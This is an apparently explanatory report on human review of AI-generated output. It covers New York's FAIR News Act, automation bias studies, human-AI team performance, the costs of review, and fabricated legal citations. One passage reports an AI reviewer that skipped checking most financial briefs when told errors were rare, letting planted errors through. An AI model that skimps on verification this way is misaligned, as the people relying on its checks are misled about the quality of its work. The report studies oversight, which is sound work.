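New York's FAIR News Act, in the Senate version that passed, requires a conspicuous label on news content that generative AI substantially created. The attorney general can ask a court to stop violations, and the court can impose a penalty of $1,000 for the first offence and $5,000 for each later one. The bill passed the Senate by 53 votes to 7 and the Assembly by 130 to 1, according to the Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). No other state bill on AI in news media has advanced as far, according to the Ethics and Journalism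 Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*.

The bill exempts content that is eligible for copyright registration. American copyright requires a human author, so the exemption depends on what a person wrote rather than what she checked. If an editor verifies every fact in an AI draft and finds nothing to change, she has written none of it, and the text still needs a label. A colleague who rewrites the draft in her own style without checking anything may be able to remove the label. Under the Commission's guidelines, only the editor's text could run without a label.

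| Rule | Must someone review AI-made text? | Does reviewed text need a label? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(4), AI Act | No, but review can replace the label | No, if someone holds editorial responsibility | National authorities |
| Politico's union contract | Yes, if AI assists newsgathering | The AI clause does not require one | The union, through arbitration |
| FAIR News Act as introduced | Yes | Yes, unless eligible for copyright | The bill did not say |
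| FAIR News Act as passed by the legislature | No | Yes, unless eligible for copyright | The state attorney general |

The FAIR News Act still needs Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. BillTrack50, which tracks legislation, shows no action since the bill passed on 5 June 2026, and no signature or veto appears to have been reported by early December. In November Hochul vetoed a different bill, which would have required AI platforms to warn users that their output may be inaccurate. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports her objection that the bill would have covered artistic and expressive content and might have violated free-speech protections. The FAIR News Act applies only to news media, though it defines them broadly enough to include entertainment programming.

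### Does reviewed text need a label?

Under Article 50(4), a publisher can drop the label once someone has properly reviewed the text. Under New York's original bill, review alone would not have removed it. The argument for dropping the label has three premises:

1. Review removes the risk that a label would warn readers about.
2. If an error gets through, a responsible publisher answers for it, and that is protection enough.
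3. Outsiders can tell whether review took place, so a publisher cannot simply pretend.

The first premise is false as stated, because reviewers miss errors. Defenders can reply that editors also miss errors in human-written copy, which carries no warning, so the relevant comparison is between reviewed AI text and reviewed human text. Suppose that 5 percent of reporters' drafts and 15 percent of a model's drafts contain a serious error, and that an editor catches 80 percent of the faulty drafts from each. Errors remain in 1 percent of the reporters' articles and 3 percent of the model's. With a better model, the gap could close or reverse. But a reporter who attended a council meeting can also tell her editor what happened there. If a model worked from the minutes, the editor may be the first person to check the story.

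Labels also tell readers where a text came from, and checking the text for errors does not change that. The European Commission wants people to know when content comes from AI so that they can make informed decisions. WGA East, a writers' union that backed the New York bill, likewise praises it for requiring disclosure when a human did not generate the news.

The best reply is that if reviewed and unreviewed text carried the same label, a publisher would pay for review and look no better to readers. The EU exemption gives publishers a reason to check AI drafts, and New York's original bill would have required them to. The version of the bill that passed gives them a reason to rewrite AI drafts but not to check them.

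The second premise depends on outside pressure. Readers can complain to a named publisher, and people it defames can sue. But many errors don't wrong any particular person. A false report that the council has closed the library misleads thousands of residents without giving any of them a legal claim. Politico was clearly responsible for its own home page, yet the errors in Live Summaries stayed up. The pressure that finally worked came from staff who had a contract to enforce. They filed their first grievances in August 2024 and did not succeed until 2026.

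Defenders have a good answer if the review was genuine. They can say that the Commission requires responsibility in addition to review, so responsibility only has to cover the errors that an honest check misses. For those errors, readers get roughly the protection they already have with human-written news.

The third premise is the weakest, because outsiders usually cannot tell whether an expert has checked an AI-written article or nobody has read it. A byline does not prove that a reporter reviewed the text. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, an executive at the newspaper chain McClatchy said the company would put reporters' bylines on AI-generated content wherever a union contract did not prohibit this. Politico's contract forbids using a journalist's byline over their protest. A published AI policy does not show that anyone followed it, though it may reassure readers.

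Readers may not need to see the review if a regulator can demand evidence of it. The Politico case gives this view some support, since a senior editor's testimony established that editorial staff did not review Report-Builder's output. But the union knew where to look for evidence, and its contract entitled it to a hearing. If a publisher's staff stayed silent, a regulator would need documents, and paragraphs 133 to 138 do not require publishers to keep a record for each text.

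A useful record would show who checked which version and against what sources. Anyone could then compare that version with the published one and find changes made after sign-off. A publisher could also tell readers how the text was produced, and get credit for the review, with a note such as "Drafted with AI and checked against the council minutes by our local government editor". A dishonest publisher could print the same note, so a regulator would still need the record.

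## Whether reviewers catch the errors of automated systems

Reviewers can compare every item with its source, as the rules require, and still miss errors. Experiments with radiologists, physicians and volunteers show four common ways this happens. In automation bias, reviewers follow the system's suggestion, or take the lack of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong, despite contrary evidence. In anchoring, their judgement shifts towards the first answer they see. Their attention can also fall during a long, uneventful watch. And when errors are rare, reviewers may miss them because they have stopped expecting them.

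### Wrong suggestions and false silence

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

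When the system's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8 percent correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8 percent and very experienced ones 45.5 percent.

The result is dramatic but calls for some caution. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment compares good advice with bad advice, not with no advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, that it erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. It is hard to say whether these differences make the experiment overstate or understate the problem in practice. Radiologists with real patients may look harder, but they have far less reason to suspect a system that rarely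 errs than one that is wrong in 30 percent of cases.

A smaller experiment does include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans the system marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that experience fully protects against the system's errors, and Dratsch and colleagues found that it does not.

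An automated system can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the system failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with AI. The study was small and deliberately included many system errors, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But the same danger is easy to overlook in the benefits office, where a caseworker may read an unflagged file less carefully than he would have before software began flagging suspicious claims.

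### Seeing the answer first

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues isolated this anchoring effect by varying when 19 veterinary radiologists saw an AI's findings while keeping the findings the same. Radiologists who had to record a provisional finding before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often.

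Making their own judgement first led reviewers to agree with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so they became no better at telling its correct answers from its errors. It also made them less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer.

Newsroom editors usually review automated drafts in an order that encourages anchoring. The duty editor reads the model's draft before the press release, so she already has a version of the story in mind and may read the release to confirm that version.

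### Long watches and rare errors

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They missed about 15 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that. The task needs no expertise, so the decline reflects failing attention. Someone on the loop does similar work, since they only occasionally have to act. A person in the loop handles every item, but repeated approvals also cause fatigue.

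Rarity causes people to miss targets even when they watch only briefly. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered pictures for a tool missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one. The miss rate rose to 16 percent when one picture in ten contained a tool and to 30 percent when one in a hundred did, although the tools were no harder to see.

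Suppose the caseworker behaves like Wolfe's volunteers, and that a software update cuts the system's error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 10 |
| Share he misses | 16 percent | 30 percent |
| Errors he catches | 84 | 7 |
| Errors that reach claimants | 16 | 3 |

Claimants are better off after the update because about a fifth as many errors get through. The system makes a tenth as many errors as before, but the caseworker misses almost twice the share of them. He also now catches 7 errors in 1,000 files, down from 84.

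This is partly reasonable. Suppose he notices an odd income figure, of a kind 20 times as common in wrong recommendations as in correct ones. Before the update, the odds that a recommendation was wrong were 1 to 9, so the odd figure raises them to 20 to 9, or a probability of 69 percent. After the update, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same figure raises the probability to only 17 percent. If he rejects whatever is probably wrong, he should reject the file before the update and approve it after. But if wrongly refusing someone housing support does ten times the damage of a needless second look, a 17 percent chance of error is ample reason to take that second look.

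The rarity of errors also makes it hard to apply test results to practice. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) gave radiologists mammograms from equal numbers of women with cancer and healthy women. In a large Swedish screening trial, radiologists found five or six cancers per 1,000 women. Reviewers probably catch a larger share of errors in a test that contains many than they do in their ordinary work.

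### Fluent answers and professional advice

Language models answer in confident prose, often with reasons. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people handle such answers in three experiments with 1,372 participants. Participants worked on seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

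Most participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and were free to ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale. In the first experiment, people with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. After consulting it, they followed its answer 93 percent of the time when it was right and 80 percent when it was wrong.

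Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In an interview with Wharton Executive Education (2026), Nave contrasts this with using a calculator, which does one piece of arithmetic while the person still does the reasoning.

The 80 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, and accuracy is a better measure. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to reach by themselves, so some participants counted as following it would have made the same mistake alone.

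| Correct answers | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, ordinary conditions | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

By this measure, wrong answers from the chatbot lowered participants' performance in the first experiment by about 14 percentage points, even counting the puzzles on which they never opened it. Access to the chatbot also made them overconfident. Those with access rated their confidence at 77 percent on average, against 65 percent for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

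The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Those who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71 percent of the puzzles when it was right and 12 percent when it was wrong. Without the time limit, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. The time limit made people less accurate in both cases, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that it made them worse at telling good advice from bad.

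In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 percent of the wrong chatbot answers they saw, compared with 20 percent in the comparison group. They also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. But people with pay and feedback also did much better without the chatbot, and when it was wrong, they still scored about 19 points below that higher level (bottom row of the table).

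The participants were solving puzzles, and nobody had asked them to review anything. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the experiments were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon" and not a complete account of how people use AI. Professionals with relevant knowledge might do better.

Sánchez also reviews a trial closer to professional work, in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For about half of them, the researchers had planted clinically serious errors in the model's advice on three cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when it was attributed to a human expert as when it was attributed to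 AI. So part of the problem is how people take advice when they are unsure, whether it comes from a person or from AI.

How far this applies to the duty editor depends on what she has to check. Sánchez offers the untested hypothesis that AI helps most where people can verify its output with little effort. In one colonoscopy trial, software that marked possible growths on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. The doctor only had to look at the marked spot, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If Sánchez is right, an editor with the press release should catch a changed figure fairly reliably, but may well miss a misleading emphasis, because detecting it requires working out the story herself.

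### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

A reviewer using an automated system can do better than she would alone but worse than the system would alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported the differences as Hedges' g, which measures them in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

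On average, the combinations of person and AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.23, so they did not reach what Gaube and colleagues call synergy.

The combination fell short of the better partner by 0.27 when people chose among set options, but came out 0.19 ahead when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. That gain rested on only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. An editor who reworks a model's draft is doing something like creation, while one who can only publish or reject it is making a decision, the kind of task where the combination fell short.

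Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell 0.54 below the AI when the AI was better.

In October 2026 the same three researchers updated their findings for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found and read the studies, and the researchers checked samples of the agents' work. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people working with AI fell 0.35 short of whichever of the two did better alone, or 0.20 short when the most unusual experiments were excluded. The shortfall remains with more capable models, at least in peer-reviewed experiments, many of which probably used models that are now old.

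The difference between decision and creation tasks may partly reflect whether the AI or the person was stronger alone. In the newer analysis, the AI alone clearly outperformed people on decision tasks, while the two were about equal on creation tasks. Combinations also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. The 2024 analysis could barely examine this pattern because only three of its experiments had assigned separate subtasks in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, since studies that divide the work may differ in other ways too.

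Simple arithmetic explains why a gain is so hard to get. Suppose that on 100 housing claims the system alone is right 90 times and the caseworker alone 80 times:

- on 74 claims, both are right;
- on 16, only the system is right;
- on 6, only the caseworker is right;
- on 4, both are wrong.

If he always defers to the system, the pair scores 90. To do better, he has to overrule it on some of the 6 claims where only he is right, and on fewer of the 16 where only the system is right. Tossing a coin on all 22 would bring the pair down to 85. He must choose correctly on more than 16 of the 22, or 73 percent, to improve on the system. Perfect choices would bring the pair to 96.

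Review can therefore produce a gain only under two conditions. The caseworker must be right on some claims that the system gets wrong, and he must be able to tell whether to trust himself or the system when they disagree. The second condition gets harder to meet as the system improves. If the system were right on 98 claims, and he alone were right on just 1, he would have to choose correctly in more than 19 of 20 disagreements to produce a gain.

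Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this in the 2024 paper with an earlier experiment in which two tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73 percent accurate on each. People who sorted genuine hotel reviews from fake ones were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People who classified birds were 81 percent accurate alone and 90 percent accurate with the AI, which was better than either alone. If the errors had been independent, at least one partner would have been right on 88 percent of the reviews and 95 percent of the birds, so the people classifying birds achieved most of the possible gain. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This fits both results, but the experiment did not test it directly.

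### When the system is far better than the reviewer

Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO complicates the argument for having a physician approve every diagnosis. Microsoft AI presented the system in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that the system simulates a panel of clinical experts. MAI-DxO works through a case step by step and weighs what each further test would add against its cost.

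Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83 percent of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians did so in 22 percent without reference materials and 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches. On emergency admissions, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent. These figures come from *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report on the study, which appeared in *Science*.

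The physicians worked without the system, so the study did not measure how well they would have reviewed its answers, but its results are discouraging. If the errors of physicians and the system on the difficult cases were independent, only the physician, working with references, would be right in about 6 cases in 100, and only the system in about 53. To match the system's accuracy, a physician choosing between the two answers would need to choose correctly in about nine in ten of these cases. In practice, both probably get the hardest cases wrong, so the physician could correct the system even less often.

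In an older trial that Sánchez recounts, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with access and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not measure why access helped so little, but the researchers suggest that physicians prompted the model poorly and tended to dismiss correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. If that is right, the physicians made the opposite mistake from the radiologists who followed bad advice, and a remedy that only makes reviewers more sceptical would make such cases worse.

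There are good reasons not to read too much into the Microsoft result. 박 cites TechCrunch's point that in a hospital, specialists or teams would handle cases this hard. A specialist who was right 70 percent of the time could add much more. Journal cases also come with the facts already gathered, whereas in practice someone has to notice the rash or learn that the patient stopped taking her pills. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

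The result undermines the assumption that a generalist's approval makes a diagnosis safer. A hospital may still want a physician to sign so that the patient can talk to someone or so that someone is accountable. If the aim is accuracy, the hospital would do better to give the physician the parts of the job where she knows something the system does not, such as whether the patient would accept the treatment.

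### Which remedies work

The natural way to counter anchoring is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the system's. In Fogliato's experiment this took no measurable extra time, which surprised the researchers, but the radiologists had to examine the images anyway. An editor who wrote her own item before opening the model's would lose all the time the model was supposed to save. She could instead first note the names, ages and charges from the press release, which takes a minute and covers the details where an error in the draft does most harm.

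A reviewer who judges a case before seeing the AI's output can still be falsely reassured by it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms alone and then reconsidered them with AI. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked, but when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves.

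There is little evidence that explanations and confidence scores reduce automation bias by showing reviewers which outputs to trust, and both give reviewers more to read. In the 2024 analysis, neither significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI explained itself, but this finding was exploratory and measured overall performance, not whether people caught the AI's errors. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer. Thomas Dratsch has proposed showing radiologists the probability of each output, according to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, but this would help only if the system reported lower probabilities when it was wrong.

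Warnings and general training seem to give reviewers little protection against wrong advice. The 20-hour course did not keep the 44 physicians from being misled, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it could not measure whether the course helped at all. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

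Pay and immediate feedback had a clearer effect in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, where participants given both rejected wrong answers twice as often. Because the two were tested together, we can't tell how much each contributed. Immediate feedback is also much harder to give on a benefits claim than on a puzzle, because nobody knows yet whether the caseworker was right.

Seeded errors, which are known errors planted among real cases, avoid this problem. Because the office knows the right answer for each planted file, it can tell the caseworker at once whether he caught the error. Planting errors also makes them less rare. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that several attempts to counter the rarity effect failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked. Afterwards, volunteers kept catching more of the rare targets even without feedback.

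Planting 40 faulty files among 1,000 real ones adds only 4 percent to a caseworker's reading. If 1 percent of the real files are wrong, it raises the share of wrong files to almost 5 percent. The planted files also help estimate how many errors he misses. If he catches 28 of the 40, his detection rate is around 70 percent, though with so few files it could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 82 percent. The estimate holds only if the planted errors resemble real ones. Someone also has to remove the planted files before a claimant receives a refusal based on one.

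Regular breaks from watching are an old and simple remedy for failing attention. Mackworth found that his volunteers kept up their performance if they alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests. Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend rotating people who supervise AI agents. Rotation takes more people, unless they have other useful work to do between watches.

A second reader who sees her colleague's verdict first may anchor on it as she would on a machine's. Independent double reading avoids this but roughly doubles the work.

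The best evidence that AI can reduce the work of human review comes from breast screening. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women either to standard double reading or to a process in which AI sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read most of the low-risk mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk. According to Sánchez's account of the results, the AI-supported process found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, with 44 percent less reading. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. Radiologists still decided every case, but the system determined where a second reading would be most useful. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the additional cancers would never have caused harm.

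## What human review costs in time and money

Reviewing a system's output is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the reviewer's time and the loss of good outputs she wrongly rejects. The earlier comparison of the caseworker's caught errors with his false alarms left out the cost of his time, which also has to be counted.

### When a review pays

Suppose a share p of a system's outputs are wrong, and each wrong one does harm H if it takes effect. Without review, the expected harm per output is p × H.

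A review costs c per output. If the reviewer detects a share d of the errors, the expected harm falls to p × (1 − d) × H. If she also rejects a share f of the correct outputs, and each of these false alarms costs F, she adds a cost of (1 − p) × f × F. Review therefore pays when

p × d × H > c + (1 − p) × f × F

The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is the time or money spent on review. Both must be in the same unit, such as minutes of staff time. H should exclude the time spent fixing an error after someone finds it.

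The harm from an error (H) is usually the hardest figure to estimate. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) avoids choosing a value by calculating the break-even point instead. If an AI tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. People can agree on that threshold even if they disagree about the harm.

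### A newsroom with 200 briefs a day

A hypothetical newsroom publishes 200 short news briefs a day. A reporter needs 25 minutes to write one. A language model now drafts them almost instantly, but 4 percent of its drafts contain an error. An editor who skims a draft for 6 minutes catches 30 percent of the errors, and one who checks the facts for 20 minutes catches 85 percent.

| Per day | Staff hours | Hours saved | Errors caught | Errors published |
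|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write by hand | 83 | 0 | – | – |
| Publish drafts unread | 0 | 83 | 0 | 8 |
| 6-minute glance | 20 | 63 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 20-minute fact-check | 67 | 17 | 6.8 | 1.2 |

The fact-check takes about 47 more hours a day than the glance and catches 4.4 more errors, so each additional error caught takes about 10.6 hours.

Leaving false alarms aside, the glance is the best choice only if an average error does between 8.3 and 10.6 hours' worth of harm. Below that range, it is better not to review at all, and above it, the fact-check is better. If the editor also rejects 5 percent of the sound drafts and has a reporter rewrite them, that takes another four hours a day.

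Changing one assumption at a time shows how fragile these results are.

| Changed assumption | Hours saved by fact-checking | Hours per further error caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 10.6 |
| 1 percent of drafts contain an error | 17 | 42 |
| 10 percent of drafts contain an error | 17 | 4.2 |
| The fact-check catches 60 percent of errors | 17 | 19 |
| The fact-check takes 12 minutes | 43 | 4.5 |
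| A brief takes 15 minutes to write by hand | −17 | 10.6 |

Suppose an error does 15 hours' worth of harm. Under the original assumptions, the newsroom should fact-check each draft, but if the fact-check catches 60 percent of errors, it should only glance at them. If 1 percent of drafts are wrong, neither kind of review is worth the time. If reporters can write a brief in less than 20 minutes, a newsroom that insists on fact-checking every draft loses time by using the model.

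Reporters make mistakes too, and if 1 percent of their own briefs contained an error, they would publish two errors a day. Fact-checked AI briefs would then be faster to produce and more accurate than those reporters write themselves. Briefs that an editor only glanced at would save 63 hours but add 3.6 errors, which is worthwhile only if an error does less harm than losing about 17.6 hours of work.

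### How long to keep checking

Editors can also choose any length of check between a glance and a full fact-check. Lijo models checking as a search. In one example, if the draft contains an error, each minute of checking has about a one-in-five chance of finding it. An error the reviewer misses takes up 600 minutes later, so finding it and spending 10 minutes on the fix saves 590.

Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance that an error remains, multiplied by one-fifth and then by 590, is more than one minute. The reviewer should therefore stop when that chance falls to about 0.85 percent.

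A reviewer who follows this rule stops at the same remaining risk whether 10 percent or 1 percent of drafts are wrong, but at 1 percent she gets there about 11.5 minutes sooner. A better model therefore saves her time, but it reduces the errors that escape only once its own error rate falls below 0.85 percent, at which point she should stop checking altogether.

Trusting the model too much wastes time. If a reviewer thinks the model is ten times as reliable as it is, and its true error rate is above about 8.5 percent, she saves around 12 minutes per draft, but dealing with the extra errors turns that into a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

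Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer, not on people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial briefs, 30 percent of which contained a planted error. It let no errors through when its instructions gave the true error rate. When they gave a rate of 3 percent instead, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

People may respond to pressure similarly. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that time pressure and productivity targets lead reviewers to accept outputs routinely instead of scrutinizing them. If so, a manager who halves c by setting a quota will probably lower d as well.

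### How much time checking takes in practice

Checking AI's professional work can take up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. Lijo reports that tasks in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark take an expert 404 minutes on average, while reviewing a model's output takes 109 minutes. OpenAI's claim that leading models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts counts only the model's time. If an expert reviews every output, even an instant and perfect model makes the work at most 3.7 times faster. Lijo estimates that GPT-5, a model from 2025, makes it between 1.12 and 3.56 times faster, depending on how much work the rejected drafts need.

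*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a smaller test of software that drafts damage reports on medical devices. The software cut writing time by half and research time by a third, but the final review took twice as long. Overall, the reports took 30 percent less time, though the test compared only three reports written with the software and three written without it.

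Larger experiments have also found net savings. In studies that Lijo compiles, people using AI for writing tasks took 40 percent less time and got better grades, and consultants using it took 25 percent less time and did better work on tasks that suited the model. On a task that researchers chose because the model handled it badly, consultants with AI also finished sooner, but they gave wrong answers 14 to 25 percentage points more often. Lijo calculates that using AI on that task saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes.

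The best-known contrary result comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its early-2025 trial gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks on their own software projects. According to *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), they took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Those tools are now old, and the margin of error puts the slowdown between 2 and 39 percent. In METR's follow-up, returning developers took about 18 percent less time with AI. That estimate is weak too, because it rests on nine people and many developers had refused to work without AI.

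Total hours also don't show who does the extra work. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, based on interviews with 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics, finds that this work tends to fall on editors who were already overstretched. Scroll, an Indian news site, now limits how much AI-assisted output its staff must review.

### Review queues in software

Programmers normally submit a change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before merging it. AI has made these requests much easier to produce. GitHub reported that AI agents were opening more than 17 million a month in June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026).

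The *AI Engineering Report 2026*, from the analytics company Faros, uses data on 22,000 developers to compare the periods when teams used AI least and most. In the periods of highest use, developers completed 34 percent more tasks. But the median review time rose more than fivefold, bugs per developer rose by 54 percent, and teams merged 31 percent more pull requests without any review. Faros sells tools for managing these problems, and its comparison cannot show that AI caused them.

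Much of the fivefold increase is probably time that changes spend waiting, rather than time reviewers spend reading them. In the standard textbook model of a queue, if a reviewer can handle ten changes an hour and eight arrive per hour, each change takes 30 minutes on average, including the wait. If 9.5 arrive per hour, the average is two hours.

Reviewers may also have to do work that the author used to do. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said they judged AI-written changes partly by whether a person had explained them, tested them and taken responsibility for them. If nobody has, the reviewer must supply what is missing, which Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability debt". They also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people needed 11.8 percent more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written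 code.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in public GitHub projects, agents' pull requests had a shorter median time to merge than people's in every month it studied. Agents' changes were less likely to receive any review, but the gap was narrowing. Faster merging could mean that agents' changes are simpler or that reviewers look at them less closely.

Some projects protect their reviewers' time by rejecting submissions without review. The Ghostty terminal project automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer has not vouched for. This takes reviewers almost no time, but it also rejects good work from newcomers.

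### The verification-value paradox in law

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the need for review can cancel out most of what lawyers gain from AI. The first premise is that AI systems cannot tell whether their statements are true and do not show how they reached them. The second is that lawyers have overriding duties of honesty to the court. Yuvaraj concludes that any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to check the output by hand, which often leaves AI with negligible net value. In a newspaper commentary, Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis and adds that mistakes become more costly to clients as people trust AI more.

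*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's reply on the Canadian legal site Slaw, objects that Yuvaraj gives no measurements of how long lawyers spend on these tasks. It adds that lawyers already check everything, including junior colleagues' memos, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one. A commenter answers that a lawyer can waste a long time looking for a nonexistent case, which would not happen with ordinary research.

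Checking that citations exist has become easier. The non-profit Free Law Project offers developers a tool that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it cannot find. But *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that finding a citation does not establish that the case supports the argument, so somebody still has to read the case. And only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice if a draft gives up a point that the client could have won.

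Lawyers who do their own research read a case while finding it. With AI, reading becomes a separate step that takes just as long but is easy to skip. This supports a weaker claim than Yuvaraj's. Verification sets a minimum time for the work, but the time it takes does not have to grow whenever the tool improves. If a model drafts a brief in one minute instead of ten, the cited cases take no more time to read than before.

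Lawyers also cannot apply the cost rule and skip verification when errors are rare. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a lawyer who finds verification too expensive can decline the task, do without the tool or use it only for the parts she can verify. She can also verify everything at high cost, or verify what she can and accept responsibility for the rest, but she may not rely on the output without any review.

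Many people evidently do. At the end of 2025, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 712 decisions about AI-invented material in court cases, about 90 percent of them from that year. By 12 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company blog. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In Britain, a separate tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases on 28 October 2026, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

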